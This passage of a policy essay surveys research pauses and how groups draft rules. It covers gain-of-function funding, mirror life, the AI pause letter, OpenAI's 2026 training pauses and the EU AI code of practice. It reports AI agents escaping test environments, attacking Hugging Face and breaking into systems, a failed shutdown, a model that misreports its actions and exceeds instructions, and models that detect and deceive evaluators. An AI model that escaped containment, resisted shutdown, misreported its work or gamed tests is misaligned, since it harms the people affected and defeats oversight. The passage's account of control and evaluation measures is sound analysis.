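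This was much less precise than the influenza researchers' list. For example, ordinary mice do not readily catch MERS, so researchers who wanted to test drugs against it were adapting the virus to mice, and that counted as making it more dangerous to a mammal. Francis Collins, then the director of NIH, later said that the pause had stopped 21 projects and that NIH had made exceptions for ten of them. If nearly half of the projects deserved exceptions, the pause was probably too broad.

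During the pause, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a standing committee that advises the government on research that could be misused, had to recommend a policy. NIH commissioned the consultancy Gryphon Scientific to assess the risks and benefits. The National Academies held two public meetings, and the ethicist Michael Selgelid wrote a separate analysis of the moral questions.

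Gryphon's analysts had the most success assessing accidents. They modelled how a virus might escape from a laboratory, how often an escape would start an outbreak and how far the outbreak would spread, which let them compare an altered virus with the natural strain it came from. But they lacked good data on how often laboratory workers make mistakes, so they did not trust their figures for absolute risk and reported relative risks instead. Their treatment of theft and deliberate attack was only partly quantitative. They described in words both the benefits and the danger that published results might help an attacker.

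A government can use relative risk to choose between experiments, but it needs the absolute risk to decide whether to allow either of them. Suppose an altered virus is ten times as likely as the natural one to cause a pandemic. If work with the natural strain would cause one pandemic in a million years, work with the altered virus would cause one in 100,000 years, and many people would accept that. If work with the natural strain would cause one in 10,000 years, the altered virus would cause one in 1,000 years for every laboratory that does the work.

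In 2014 two outside scientists, Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby, estimated the absolute risk from past infections in American high-containment laboratories. They calculated that a year's work with a transmissible, virulent flu virus in one laboratory had a 0.01 to 0.1 per cent chance of starting a pandemic. At that rate, ten laboratories working for ten years would have roughly a 1 to 10 per cent chance of starting one. Fouchier replied that these figures ignored the precautions in his own laboratory, and estimated less than one pandemic in billions of years. Some of the gap arises because Lipsitch and Inglesby used the record of many ordinary laboratories, while Fouchier used the design of one unusually careful one. A regulator writing a rule for every laboratory should probably give more weight to the wider record, though it includes many laboratories with weaker safeguards than Fouchier's.

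### The case for the research and against it

Researchers who defend these experiments argue that similar mutations already occur in wild viruses. If scientists know which genetic changes let a bird virus spread between mammals, they can watch for those changes in wild strains and prepare vaccines early. Some questions about transmission are also hard to answer without a transmissible virus.

Critics answer that a list of warning signs may mislead, because the same mutation can have different effects in different strains, and that few countries sample wild viruses quickly enough to use such a list. They would rather study single viral proteins, or strains too weak to cause an epidemic. They also object that the people who would die in a pandemic have not agreed to the risk and may see little of the benefit.

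Both sides could accept parts of the Gryphon assessment because it did not settle the most important number. In May 2016 the advisory board concluded that most gain-of-function research needed no extra oversight, but it recommended a special review for a small subset that might produce a virus both highly transmissible and highly virulent in people.

### From review to prohibition

In December 2017 the government ended the pause by adopting a review procedure along these lines. Officials had decided who would judge the risk in each case, although nobody had shown that it was acceptable. A funding agency such as NIH would refer worrying proposals to a committee in the health department. NIH referred only a handful over the next several years, and critics complained that the department would not say who sat on the committee.

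In 2024 the government wrote a broader policy that combined this review with older rules on research open to misuse. It was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". The order also gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy, but the office took more than fourteen months.

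The resulting *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, prohibits federal funding for research that seeks any of seven outcomes, or has a substantial risk of producing one, if the result could seriously harm society. The outcomes include making a biological agent more harmful or transmissible, helping it resist drugs or vaccines, and recreating an extinct one. Research with a smaller risk of producing such an outcome can go ahead if a single independent body reviews it and is satisfied that it will not cross into the prohibited category.

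Earlier rules on research open to misuse relied on lists of named pathogens. The new approach is harder to evade by choosing an organism that isn't listed, but it leaves much more to judgement. An outcome counts as possible if relevant experts would expect it with "a non-trivial likelihood". A laboratory cannot measure this likelihood, as it could the limit in NIH's 1976 test for weakened bacteria, and two honest reviewers could easily disagree about it.

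The lead researcher must first state in writing whether a proposal falls into either category, and an official at the institution must certify the application. The review body may audit up to a quarter of the proposals that researchers say fall into neither category. A researcher whose work unexpectedly becomes dangerous must stop and notify the funder within 24 hours. Researchers and institutions that violate the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

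The government also tried to fix some of the old committee's faults. The new body must publish its members' names and an annual report, and it should normally finish a review within 90 days. Expedited reviews, such as those for research needed to respond to a declared health emergency, can take up to 30 days.

The ban still applies mainly to public money. Institutions that receive federal life-science funding must look for such work in their privately funded projects and report it, but the government only "strongly encourages" institutions with no federal funding to adopt similar oversight. In a footnote, the government acknowledges that stopping the research nationwide would require further legislation.

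NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) presents the policy as the first explicit prohibition on research that can endanger American lives. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, Wain-Hobson (2026) welcomes the end of federal support for experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's. Wain-Hobson, a virologist and longtime critic of such work, also approves of the policy's review of borderline cases, because no list can anticipate everything biologists might do.

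Other specialists fear that the ban will cover research that helps control disease. Healthcare Purchasing News' *New Policy Ends Federally Supported Gain-of-Function Research* reports the American Society for Microbiology's warning that the ban could hinder the country's response to outbreaks. Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) reports similar worries among infectious disease and biosafety experts about limiting work that is already carefully regulated. How much useful research the country loses will depend largely on how the review body treats borderline proposals.

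Those proposals were still pending in the summer of 2026. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice to grant holders issued on 28 July, continued the hold on every project the agency had flagged under the 2025 order until agencies had issued detailed guidance and set up the review body, steps due in October and November. Administrative delay had therefore stopped some researchers' work for more than a year, and they could not have resumed sooner by showing that their experiments were safe.

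A funding ban has replaced the pause for research in the prohibited category. The White House must review the policy at least every four years, but it has not said what evidence would persuade it to fund such work again.

### Mirror life

A footnote in the 2026 policy also extends the ban on making biological agents more harmful to the creation of mirror organisms, which do not currently exist. Many biological molecules come in two forms that mirror each other like left and right hands, and living things on Earth use mostly one form of each. For example, their proteins consist of left-handed amino acids, and their DNA is right-handed. A mirror organism would use the opposite forms.

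Chemists already make individual mirror molecules, which can last longer as drugs because the body's enzymes have trouble breaking them down. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, add that these molecules provoke weaker immune reactions. The same qualities would be alarming in something that could reproduce. Immune systems recognise many microbes by the shape of their molecules, so a mirror bacterium might infect people, animals and plants without setting off their normal defences. The viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not affect it much either.

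In December 2024, 38 scientists set out this argument in *Science* and in a technical report of about 300 pages. Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, one of the lead authors, had earlier worked towards making a mirror cell. The group thought that building one would take at least another decade and a lot of money. According to slides published by the National Academies, the group held that countermeasures were possible but would probably not prevent widespread harm, and that the benefits of a whole organism were small compared with those of the molecules.

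The authors therefore proposed different treatment for different kinds of work:

- Nobody should create mirror bacteria, given what is known now.
- Work on mirror molecules for medicine should continue, as should work on synthetic cells of the ordinary kind.
- Researchers should study the risks openly, using methods that do not bring anyone closer to making the organism.
- Scientists and governments should consider rules for the technologies that would come just before it.

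They offered these proposals as a starting point for discussion. The American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025) reported plans for meetings at the Institut Pasteur in Paris, the University of Manchester and the National University of Singapore. Participants at the fiftieth-anniversary meeting at Asilomar also discussed the subject. Adamala told Michigan Public that the scientists of 1975 were combining properties of existing organisms, which she considered very different from engineering something that nature has never produced.

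Before the Manchester conference in September 2025, the synthetic biologist John Glass said that "pretty much everybody agrees" mirror cells would be a bad thing, according to Gizmodo's *Scientists Gather to Confront the Doomsday Risks of Mirror Life* (2025). Opinion is less settled among people who would have to oversee the work. The University of Kent's *A New Social Compact to Grapple with ‘Mirror Life’* reports that 125 biosafety officers, scientists, ethicists and policy staff polled at another event were notably uncertain about how risky creating mirror life would be.

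Most of the dispute concerns precursors. A mirror version of the ribosome, which cells use to build proteins, would let chemists make long mirror proteins far more easily, but it would also remove one of the obstacles to a mirror cell. According to points collected by the National Academies, mirror molecules offer significant benefits and few risks. The points include suggestions to map the steps between the molecules and the organism, to find where a clear line could go, and to use more precise terms. "Mirror life research" can mean anything from developing a drug to creating a living cell, so a funder that bans it might also block drug research.

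Some scientists think the alarm is premature. Andrew Ellington, a biochemist at the University of Texas at Austin, compared restrictions at this stage to banning the transistor because of cybercrime that might follow decades later. Ting Zhu, whose laboratory in China makes mirror-image enzymes, has argued that fear of a hypothetical organism should not stop research on useful molecules. The 2024 proposals would let most of that research continue, so Zhu mainly disagrees with people who want to restrict research at an earlier stage. Ellington's comparison is weaker than it looks because society could respond to cybercrime as it appeared, while a mirror bacterium that had spread through soil and water might be impossible to remove.

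At a panel in Geneva in June 2026, Gérard Escher of GESDA, a Swiss foundation focused on emerging science, argued for narrow red lines rather than a broad framework meant to anticipate every danger. GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026) also reports that he worried public stories about mirror life were going beyond the science.

As a softer alternative to a red line, a group of scholars led by the sociologist John Evans has proposed a series of points where researchers would stop and discuss whether to go on. A reply in Issues in Science and Technology's *A Firebreak for Mirror Life* calls this an excellent procedure for legitimate researchers, but objects that it overlooks anyone who wants to make the organism to cause harm. Such a person would not stop to deliberate, and could use whatever the careful researchers had published before they stopped. If deliberate misuse is the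 main worry, the line has to come early enough that the remaining steps are still very hard, which means giving up some useful chemistry.

Stopping now requires little sacrifice, because no company sells mirror bacteria and hardly anyone's career depends on making them. In Collingridge's terms, people are trying to settle the matter while control is easy, and they have a fairly detailed account of the harm, which is unusual at this stage. But an agreement is also easy to abandon when everyone gives up little to join it, and this one will be seriously tested only when a laboratory is close enough to making mirror bacteria to gain something by carrying on.

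It is also unclear how the pause could end. The only direct way to find out how a mirror bacterium behaves is to make one. Researchers can learn a good deal by exposing immune cells to mirror molecules, and if those cells responded strongly, the case against making the organism would weaken. Nobody has yet said how strong a response would be enough to end the pause. That may not matter much, because the organism itself would offer so few benefits.

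### The AI pause letter of 2023

AI developers are in a very different position because their work is already under way and earns them a great deal of money. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Tens of thousands of people signed, including Elon Musk and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. They wanted laboratories and outside experts to use the time to write shared safety protocols, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not pause.

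No leading laboratory paused in response, and no government forced one to. Musk founded a new AI company, xAI, the same year. Unlike the biologists of 1974, most of the signatories were asking other people to stop. They also set a time limit instead of a condition for resuming, so a laboratory could have waited six months and resumed without learning anything.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, thinks the idea made little sense at the time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argues that the models of 2023 could not act coherently on their own or deceive people to any significant degree, so safety researchers would have had nothing useful to study. This is a good objection to a pause for research, but a weaker one to a pause for writing rules and building institutions, which the letter's signatories also wanted and which did not depend on more capable models.

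### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

In mid-July 2026 an AI agent based on two OpenAI models left its closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. More than 1,000 technology workers then signed a petition asking the US government to support a coordinated slowdown, as ARY News' *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack* (2026) reports. OpenAI also had early evidence that its next major model, Astra, might reach the level of hacking ability that the company's rules call "Critical".

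OpenAI announced its response on 18 August. For two weeks it had stopped reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and a scoring system rewards success, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run and much other work on Astra were still on hold. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the company meanwhile tightened the isolation of its research computers, had people attack them to look for weaknesses, and expanded automatic monitoring, which added about 20 per cent to the computing power used by the activity it monitored. Before starting the large run, it wanted evidence from smaller runs that the model behaved well and that the safeguards worked.

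This was a real but limited interruption. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, still expected to release a new model soon and said the delay would affect later ones. GPT-6 Astra came out in September. Outsiders had little way to check what had happened. *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026), a report from the Chinese outlet Yicai, describes readers asking what evidence anyone outside the company would see. Some suspected that a laboratory could present a disappointing training run as a safety pause.

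The next pause was broader but shorter. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models on 20 September after a research model got through a gap in its restrictions and reached the internet. Singh's Reuters report, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, dates the lapse to 2 September, while other accounts place it on the 20th. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), a law firm's review of the month, describes an incident on 20 September in which an automatic shutdown failed and engineers had to stop a model by hand after more than two hours.

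OpenAI resumed work on 1 October with additional safeguards. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company now trains frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models try to break out of the system. Three weeks after work resumed, METR and Redwood Research, two outside groups that test AI safety, reported several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system. OpenAI may have been right to resume, since no large computer system is free of faults, but nobody outside the company had to agree that it was ready.

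During this second pause, OpenAI also cancelled the release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and more inclined to go beyond its instructions. The Wall Street Journal report quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* shows that this model was not among those whose training had stopped. Cancelling it kept a flawed product from customers but did not stop any research, since OpenAI hoped to train further models from the same base.

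### The call to slow down

Amodei published his essay on 12 September, between the two pauses. He said he had changed his mind about slowing down because AI systems were doing more and more of the work of building their successors, and because the Hugging Face attack had shown how a group of agents could go wrong together. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if researchers used the time to learn how to make them safe. Today's models, unlike those of 2023, misbehave in ways researchers can study.

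He did not propose that anyone stop training. His plan has three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators access like that of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices and report on them.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

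Anthropic committed only to the first step, which makes a slowdown easier to verify but does not cause one. Altman agreed that the industry should "pace the frontier" and promised similar access. Sharma (2026), in *From AI race to AI brakes*, found that the other endorsements were looser. Musk wrote that Amodei was right and recalled his own idea that competitors should examine one another's models before release. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind linked the essay to his proposal for an industry standards body. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagreed, arguing that laboratories already had strong incentives to move at a safe pace.

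The second step raises a problem under competition law, because an agreement among rivals to limit their progress closely resembles a cartel. Amodei asked for a narrow exemption. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said he was "deeply suspicious" of companies that sought one while also lobbying for new rules, since both could protect them from new competitors. The influenza researchers of 2012 did not face this problem because they were not competing for customers.

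Competition with China limits the plan further. Qubit's *Az Anthropic vezére szerint ideje globálisan lassítani az AI-fejlesztéseket* (2026) points out that Amodei would slow down only as far as American companies' lead allows, and wants to protect that lead by keeping advanced chips from China. The length of any slowdown would then depend partly on how fast Chinese laboratories were moving, so it could end before safety researchers had learned what they needed to know.

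*Coordinated Pausing*, a proposal for frontier developers, had already described ways to base a pause on test results. Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities, stop if a model failed, and resume only after reaching set safety thresholds. In the weakest version, each company decides for itself whether to pause, under public pressure. In others, companies agree in advance to stop together, or one auditor tests everyone's models and a failure at any company stops them all. In the strongest, the law requires the tests and the pause. OpenAI's pauses were close to the weakest version, and Amodei's second step would move the industry towards a collective agreement.

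Another delay followed that autumn, when Anthropic postponed the pretraining of new frontier models by six weeks. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), the company said it had decided this independently of any security incidents. OpenAI complained that its own pause had weakened its position against competitors, and that it had stopped without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards.

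OpenAI's leaders then proposed common thresholds. Before crossing one with its next model, a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. For the first threshold, the main question would be whether people could still monitor what the model was doing. They suggested measuring capability partly by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts the next part of a text. But Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged that the scores are hard to compare between laboratories and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculated its published scores with internal code, so outsiders can't check them. The company also left open who would enforce the thresholds.

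## How a group arrives at an agreed text

OpenAI could publish its proposed thresholds without asking anyone, but other companies will probably adopt common thresholds only if they can accept the wording. The procedure a group uses to settle the wording affects what the text says, because it determines who writes the draft, who can block a sentence and what happens to objections.

### Four procedures

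The Asilomar organisers wrote a draft overnight and called for a show of hands. A vote like this is quick and shows how many people object. Those outvoted can write a minority report, but the majority does not have to change the text to address their objections.

Votes also give power to whoever decides their order. Suppose nine committee members must choose between a strict, a moderate and a lax rule:

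- Three prefer the strict rule, then the moderate one, then the lax one.
- Three prefer the moderate rule, then the lax one, then the strict one.
- Three prefer the lax rule, but would take a strict rule that reassures the public over a moderate one that doesn't.

Suppose a committee of nine votes on strict, moderate and lax versions of a text, two at a time. Strict beats moderate, moderate beats lax, and lax beats strict, each by six to three. If the chair holds one version back and then puts it against the winner of the first vote, the version held back always wins. Few committees divide so neatly, but members should still ask why the chair has chosen a particular order.

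The Delphi method avoids both the meeting and the vote. Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer developed it with colleagues at RAND in the 1950s, partly because senior or talkative people tend to dominate discussions. It usually works like this:

1. An organiser chooses a panel of experts and sends them all the same questions.
2. They answer separately and give their reasons.
3. The organiser sends back a summary of the answers and reasons, without names.
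4. The experts reconsider, and the organiser asks anyone far from the middle of the range to explain why.
5. The rounds continue until the answers stop changing or the organiser reaches a planned limit.

In an early trial of the Delphi method, seven specialists estimated how many atomic bombs an enemy would need to cripple American arms production. Their first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000, and their last from about 170 to 360. The spread of the answers shows how much the experts still disagree. But a narrower spread does not prove that they are closer to the truth, since some people move towards the middle only because they can see where it is. The method also works better for estimates than for negotiation, because an anonymous panellist can't offer to accept one rule in return for another.

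The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, works by "rough consensus". Anyone can join its discussions, so a head count would mean little. The chair of a working group listens for objections, sometimes asking people to hum for or against a proposal, and judges whether the group has dealt with them. The engineer Pete Resnick explains in a 2014 guide that the group must address every objection but need not accommodate it. One person who has found a real flaw can therefore hold up a text that a hundred others like, but dislike alone is not enough to hold it up, however many people share it. Anyone who thinks the chair has misjudged the consensus can appeal.

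Rough consensus is harder to use for safety rules than for engineering decisions. Engineers can often settle an argument by writing the program and seeing whether it works, but that test can't settle how much risk the public should accept or who should pay to reduce it.

In open drafting, a few people write a text, publish it, collect comments and revise it, usually several times. Hundreds of people can take part, but the drafters decide which objections to act on. Unless the drafters explain their choices, commenters can see what changed but not who wanted the change or why. The European Union drafted its code of practice on general-purpose AI this way.

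### How the European code was drafted

The AI Act requires companies with the most advanced models to evaluate them, assess and reduce "systemic" risks (large-scale harms linked to the most advanced capabilities), report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The act gives little detail about how they should do this. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that legislators added general-purpose AI late in the process. Formal standards would have taken too long, so the act provided for a code of practice, due by 2 May 2025.

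The Commission's AI Office chose 13 independent experts to chair or vice-chair four working groups and write the code. One group covered transparency and copyright, and the others covered risk assessment, technical safeguards and company governance. The office looked for people with relevant expertise and no financial interest in the outcome. The experts it chose included Yoshua Bengio, who had signed the 2023 pause letter, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament.

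More than 1,000 stakeholders contributed to the code, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). The chairs counted 427 written submissions to an opening consultation, 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second. Participants had two weeks to comment on the first draft, using a form that had them rate individual measures.

The chairs were fairly open about their reasoning. They included unresolved questions throughout the first draft, and in the second they added boxes explaining what they had changed and who had objected. They had also planned to attach performance indicators to the commitments, but in the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) they dropped the indicators and told participants not to expect them back. This made the code shorter but removed some of the terms that were easiest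 to check, such as an indicator that would have given outside assessors access to a released model within 30 days of a formal request.

### External assessment, from first draft to last

The requirement that outsiders examine a model before its release changed in every draft.

| Text | What outsiders must do before release | When a company can go without them |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | "Sufficient" independent expert testing | No list of exceptions, though the commitment applies "as appropriate" |
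| Second draft, December 2024 | Relevant parts of the risk assessment | It has the expertise itself and can show that the model adds no risk beyond models already on the EU market, or it cannot find a qualified assessor |
| Third draft, March 2025 | A risk assessment, including tests of the model | The model can be deemed sufficiently safe |
| Final text, July 2025 | Tests of the model, in addition to the company's own | The model is at least about as safe as a suitable reference model, or the company cannot find a qualified evaluator |

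In the European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), the chairs asked when outside assessment would be unnecessary or counterproductive, and how to allow for the small number of organisations able to do it. Companies replied that the field was too young for a strict mandate. They also feared that outside assessment would be onerous and become a system of official approval before release. Other participants wanted mandatory testing.

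The chairs compromised in the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). They defined who counts as a qualified assessor and promised assessors enough time, access and freedom to report their results. But they limited when a company needed an assessor, and stated that the company could reject the assessor's recommendations if it recorded the disagreement in its report to the AI Office.

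The commitment in the third draft included only one exception, for a model that could be deemed sufficiently safe. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, thought the safeguards overall had become much weaker since the first draft, but welcomed changes that made it harder for companies to exempt themselves from outside assessment. Slaughter and May's *AI Act's new GPAI Code out finally* reports that some industry bodies called the external assessments "burdensome". According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), there were discussions about removing the requirement.

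An appendix to the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* kept the requirement for outside assessment but narrowed its scope. Outsiders must now test the model, whereas the third draft had them assess its risks more broadly. A company that cannot find a qualified evaluator must have started looking early, for example with a public call open for 20 working days, and must then treat its own results as less certain. The appendix also suggests that 20 working days is enough time for most evaluations. It omits the second draft's promise that pre-release assessors could report their results independently.

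The exemption for a safe enough model sets fairly strict limits on capabilities. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant tests, apart from negligible or harmless differences, and the company must not foresee any materially different way for it to cause harm. A model that clearly advances the frontier should not qualify. But a company can use one of its own models as the reference, even if no outsider ever tested it, as long as it was on the market before the code came out and there are no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

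Outsiders gained more from the rules for testing after release. Companies must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model on the market, its written reasoning, and the version with the fewest safeguards. The code does not specify how many evaluators are adequate. Companies may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally may not delay publication of their findings by more than 30 working days. The exemption for safe enough models applies here too.

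### The complaint about privileged access

In April 2025 two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, reported that model companies had much better access to the chairs than everyone else. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* describes dedicated workshops for these companies, nearly half of which were American. About 350 other organisations could not attend and, according to the groups' sources, never received the minutes. At working group meetings, these organisations could not unmute themselves and had to submit questions through an online tool, then vote on which ones the chairs should answer. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft, and one participant said they were told then that only minor changes were possible.

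*Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) reports that Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, denied any "structural favouring" and said all participants had the same opportunity to engage through the same channels. That is hard to reconcile with the Commission's own announcements. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* offered dedicated workshops to model companies and member states, but said only that the chairs planned to invite civil society and other industries to additional ones. Tech Policy Press' *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* adds that leading American companies had private meetings and exclusive access to the latest text near the end of the process.

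One reason to talk to the companies separately was that they knew how their models worked and would have to carry out the measures. Google also complained that other stakeholders heavily outnumbered model developers. But the companies could refuse to sign, which would have left the Commission with a code that hardly anyone used. A civil society representative told the campaign groups that the drafters therefore had to give companies "enough to get them to sign".

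It is difficult to tell how much the access itself achieved. Google and Microsoft used identical wording to argue that large-scale illegal discrimination should move from the mandatory list of risks to the optional one, and in the third draft it did. The companies also won weaker copyright terms. They had less success against external assessment, though they may not have tried as hard. A participant from a nonprofit said resistance to it was "nothing compared to" resistance on copyright. The US government was also pressing the Commission to weaken the code, and the Commission itself had become keener on deregulation.

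The final text partly reversed the change on discrimination. The mandatory list covers four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or accidents; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. But companies must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. Gilbert + Tobin's *EU's General-Purpose AI Code* describes this as splitting the difference. IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice* reports that Brando Benifei, who helped lead the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, said companies had obtained "important concessions" and had no excuse not to uphold the code.

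Some groups had to choose whether to stay or leave, as privacy advocates had in the American facial recognition talks. Reporters Without Borders walked out of the drafting. Others stayed because they feared the code would be weaker without them, though they knew the Commission could cite their presence as approval.

### What signing means

The European Commission published its code of practice for general-purpose AI on 10 July 2025, more than two months late. The Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, and neither Alibaba nor DeepSeek is on the list.

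A company that refuses to sign the code must still comply with the AI Act. Signatories can show compliance by following the code, which the Commission says will mean less paperwork and more legal certainty. Other companies have to show it in another way, as xAI must for transparency and copyright. The model companies therefore had more reason to compromise than the companies in the facial recognition talks did.

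Lawyers and analysts disagree about how much protection a signature gives. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the protection as a "presumption of conformity", meaning regulators will assume that a company following the code complies with the law. Crowell & Moring's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published* warns that following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The law firm's reading looks safer, because the chairs had included the same warning in their drafts and the act reserves the presumption of conformity for formal European standards. The code is meant to stand in for those standards until they exist.

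### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself, order corrections and issue fines, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) explains. Companies have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply.

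The office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, one set asked about security, independent external evaluations and monitoring after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, but they reportedly included developers of some of the most advanced models. Another set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. If the answers are inadequate, the office can test a model itself.

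That summer, OpenAI's escaped AI agents attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests. Both companies told the Commission before making the incidents public, according to officials cited in Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). In October the AI Office sent both companies requests for information about the incidents.

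Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that some lawyers think the act covers only models already on the market. A Commission official replied that the office would not apply the rules to testing, but would apply them once a model left its test environment and affected the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. The code is broader than the lawyers' reading of the act. Its signatories promised to assess and reduce risks throughout a model's development, and to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model within five days of learning of the model's role. But a voluntary code cannot extend the Commission's legal powers, so the dispute may go to court.

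In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly that month or in January. Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις* reports that the Commission said it had so far only requested information and was assessing the answers. Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's annual sales. The code has helped regulators decide what to ask, but no decision has yet shown how much it protects a signatory when something goes wrong.

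### Evidence without recommendations

Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, a research review that governments commissioned at the 2023 Bletchley summit. More than 100 experts contributed to the February 2026 edition. Governments and international organisations nominate an advisory panel to comment on drafts, but the writers decide what goes in. They set out the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how well safeguards work, but do not recommend policies.

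Disagreement about evidence is easier to handle in a report than in a rule, because a report can describe both views and explain what is uncertain, while people drafting a rule eventually have to choose. For example, the 2026 report describes models that can tell when someone is testing them, which makes test results less reliable. The report's writers didn't have to say what companies should do about this, but the code's drafters did. They required companies to use the best available techniques to reduce the risk that a model deceives its evaluators.

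Governments that disagree about regulation can use the same report, but none of them has to act on it. The writers still make choices that affect policy, such as which risks get a chapter. The evidence goes out of date quickly, and the team published two shorter updates in late 2025 because it thought a yearly report was too slow.

### Statements by a small group

The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which Bengio helped convene, began in England in October 2023. They bring together a small group of senior scientists and governance specialists, many of them from China and Western countries, for a few days of private discussion that usually ends in a public statement. In Beijing in March 2024, participants proposed red lines for AI systems, including that no system should help people build weapons of mass destruction, or copy or improve itself without human approval.

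The European code contains no such list of forbidden behaviour. A small group can agree on one in a few days partly because the organisers avoid some disagreements by choosing whom to invite. Anyone who still objects can decline to sign, but readers may never find out why. Participants can also leave difficult definitions for later, such as how much of its successor's code a model may write under a rule against self-improvement. The statements bind nobody, but they show that prominent Chinese and Western scientists can agree on what to fear, which may help governments that find it harder to talk.

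### The UN dialogue

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 experts review the evidence but, like the International AI Safety Report, do not prescribe policy. The Dialogue gives all member states, along with companies, researchers and civil society, a place to discuss what to do. The Assembly limited both bodies to non-military uses of AI. It scheduled the first Dialogue for July 2026 in Geneva and the second for 2027 in New York.

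The Assembly decided that the Dialogue would produce a summary by its two co-chairs, not a treaty or a set of rules. The co-chairs can report disagreements between governments without resolving them. States do not have to agree to the text, so no state can block it by rejecting a sentence, and no state is committed to anything in it.

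## Turning a hazard into a screening requirement: synthetic DNA orders

Companies that make synthetic DNA have to decide whether to ship each order. For about twenty years, the industry and the US government have been trying to turn the worry that someone might buy the makings of a dangerous virus into a check that companies can carry out fairly consistently. A few firms began checking orders voluntarily. By October 2027, American researchers with federal life-science funding will have to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that meet a government standard.

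### What the companies sell

DNA is a chain made from four kinds of chemical units, called nucleotides, which biologists write as letters. A customer submits a sequence online, and a supplier builds the molecule and mails it. Most suppliers sell short, single-stranded pieces called oligonucleotides, or oligos. Others sell whole genes, which are usually double-stranded and much longer. Researchers use synthetic DNA to develop vaccines, drugs and diagnostic tests. Some laboratories now make their own with benchtop machines.

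Synthetic DNA can be dangerous because a virus's genome is sometimes enough to produce the virus. In 2002, scientists at the State University of New York at Stony Brook made live poliovirus without a natural sample. One of them, Eckard Wimmer, called it a warning about terrorism. In 2018, Canadian researchers published a way to make horsepox, a relative of smallpox whose genome had seemed too large to synthesize. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes how both experiments changed the policy debate.

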